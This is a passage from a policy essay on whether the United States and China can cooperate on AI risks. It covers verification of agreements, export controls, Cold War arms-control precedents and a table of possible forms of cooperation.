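But the suspicion can weaken when the danger becomes concrete. Writing for DigiChina in May 2026, Lee described how Chinese officials reacted to Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model. They first treated its abilities as American hype or as a pretext for denying China access. Later they worried that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics systems exposed. Officials came to see a greater threat without any change in Beijing's aims for AI, and Lee thinks this gives them a real incentive to support rules on misuse and cyberattacks.

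Paul Triolo suggested in the same forum that Washington consider including China in arrangements to use such models for defence. The offer would be a convincing signal because Washington would have to give something up to make it. But a model that finds weaknesses in a power grid so that engineers can repair them could also help someone attack the grid.

Export controls complicate any bargain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the United States may not need international cooperation if strong controls and very good security protect its lead. An American official who believes this has little reason to offer Beijing anything. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which foreign inspectors would find harder to count than chips bought from Nvidia. Washington could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, but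 Amodei's plan keeps them in place.

### Agreements between enemies

Countries with opposed ideologies can still reach agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about property, religion, elections and the future of the world, yet they banned all but underground nuclear tests in 1963, limited missile defences in 1972 and agreed in 1987 to destroy a whole class of missiles. In 1990 they issued a joint statement on strategic stability.

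In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy but planned to keep its own bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union refused to accept an American monopoly in the meantime and tested its own bomb three years later. Soviet leaders accepted limits on long-range missiles only in 1972, when they had roughly caught up. China may likewise refuse to freeze AI development while its laboratories are behind. DeepSeek's founder estimates that they trail by 12 to 18 months.

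The 1987 treaty also worked because inspectors had something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes equipment that told missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off. A banned Soviet SS-20 carried three warheads and a permitted SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could distinguish them without opening the canister. Inspectors have no such test for AI. The same chip can be used to train a dangerous model or to run one that answers customers' questions, and researchers' methods for examining a model's inner workings don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

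Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as a case of rivals restraining themselves together, but the treaty had no inspections and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. The later Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country demand a surprise inspection of another, but no government had ever done so, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Routine inspections under the same convention did confirm the destruction of the stockpiles that countries had declared, but inspectors are much worse at finding what a government hides.

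*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concentrates on three tasks: finding the computers used to develop AI, checking that known ones aren't running a large training job, and proving that the results of a model's safety tests are genuine. Large data centres are fairly easy to find because they need so much power and cooling. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms and hardware will eventually let developers advance frontier AI without such centres. An agreement that covered only large data centres would then miss some of the most dangerous work.

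Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic, because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That might be true of a secret government programme, but OpenAI and DeepSeek sell ordinary services while pursuing their larger goals. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by security scholars, concludes that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. It proposes an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses, but the members would still need a way to tell the two apart.

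### Shared purposes and shared fears

Most proposed forms of cooperation don't require the two governments to agree on what AI is for.

| Form of cooperation | What both sides need |
|---|---|
| Keeping dangerous models from terrorists and criminals | Fear of attacks by outsiders |
| Warnings about AI incidents | Fear of accidents and of mistaking them for attacks |
| Human control of nuclear launches | Fear of accidental war |
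| Limits on frontier models | Belief that the danger outweighs a possible victory, and a way to check compliance |
| Common rules on surveillance and political speech | Agreement about what AI is for |
| A joint superintelligence project | Agreement about what AI is for and who controls it |

Bessent's own conduct shows how little agreement the first kinds of cooperation need. Someone who sees AI as a winner-take-all race can still want safeguards against accidents. Less than a month after saying that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, he said that the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). According to The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS*, he has also presented the new talks as a guard against shared dangers while warning both countries to "harbor no illusions" about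 their differences.

The two governments also share an interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals, as Mark Esposito argues in the Berkman Klein Center's *When Guardrails Become the Stakes*, though he is unsure whether verifiable treaties will follow. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) found that when a model of the AI race includes growing risks such as misuse, rivals could benefit from cooperating against the spread of dangerous AI. But different aims can still get in the way. Chinese companies win foreign users by releasing their models' weights, so a rule against releasing the weights of dangerous models would hurt them more than it would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic, which keep their best models closed.

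Fear also doesn't guarantee that a crisis channel will work when it is needed. Thorbecke recalls that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the Pentagon called on a crisis line and Beijing declined the call. She recommends that companies and researchers also exchange information directly, since regulators may not keep up with the technology. This could spread warnings faster, although companies would hesitate to tell competitors much about their best models.

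Rules on surveillance or political speech would be harder to agree on, because the Chinese government wants some of the uses that Amodei would ban. A joint superintelligence project would be harder still, because even if engineers solved every safety problem, the two governments would have to decide whose orders the system followed.

An American who wants free elections and a Chinese official who wants the Party to stay in power would both lose to a superintelligence that nobody controlled, as IAPS points out. They could agree to limit frontier models without settling which of them was right about government. But each would have to consider the danger serious enough to give up a chance of winning, and be able to check that the other had given it up too.
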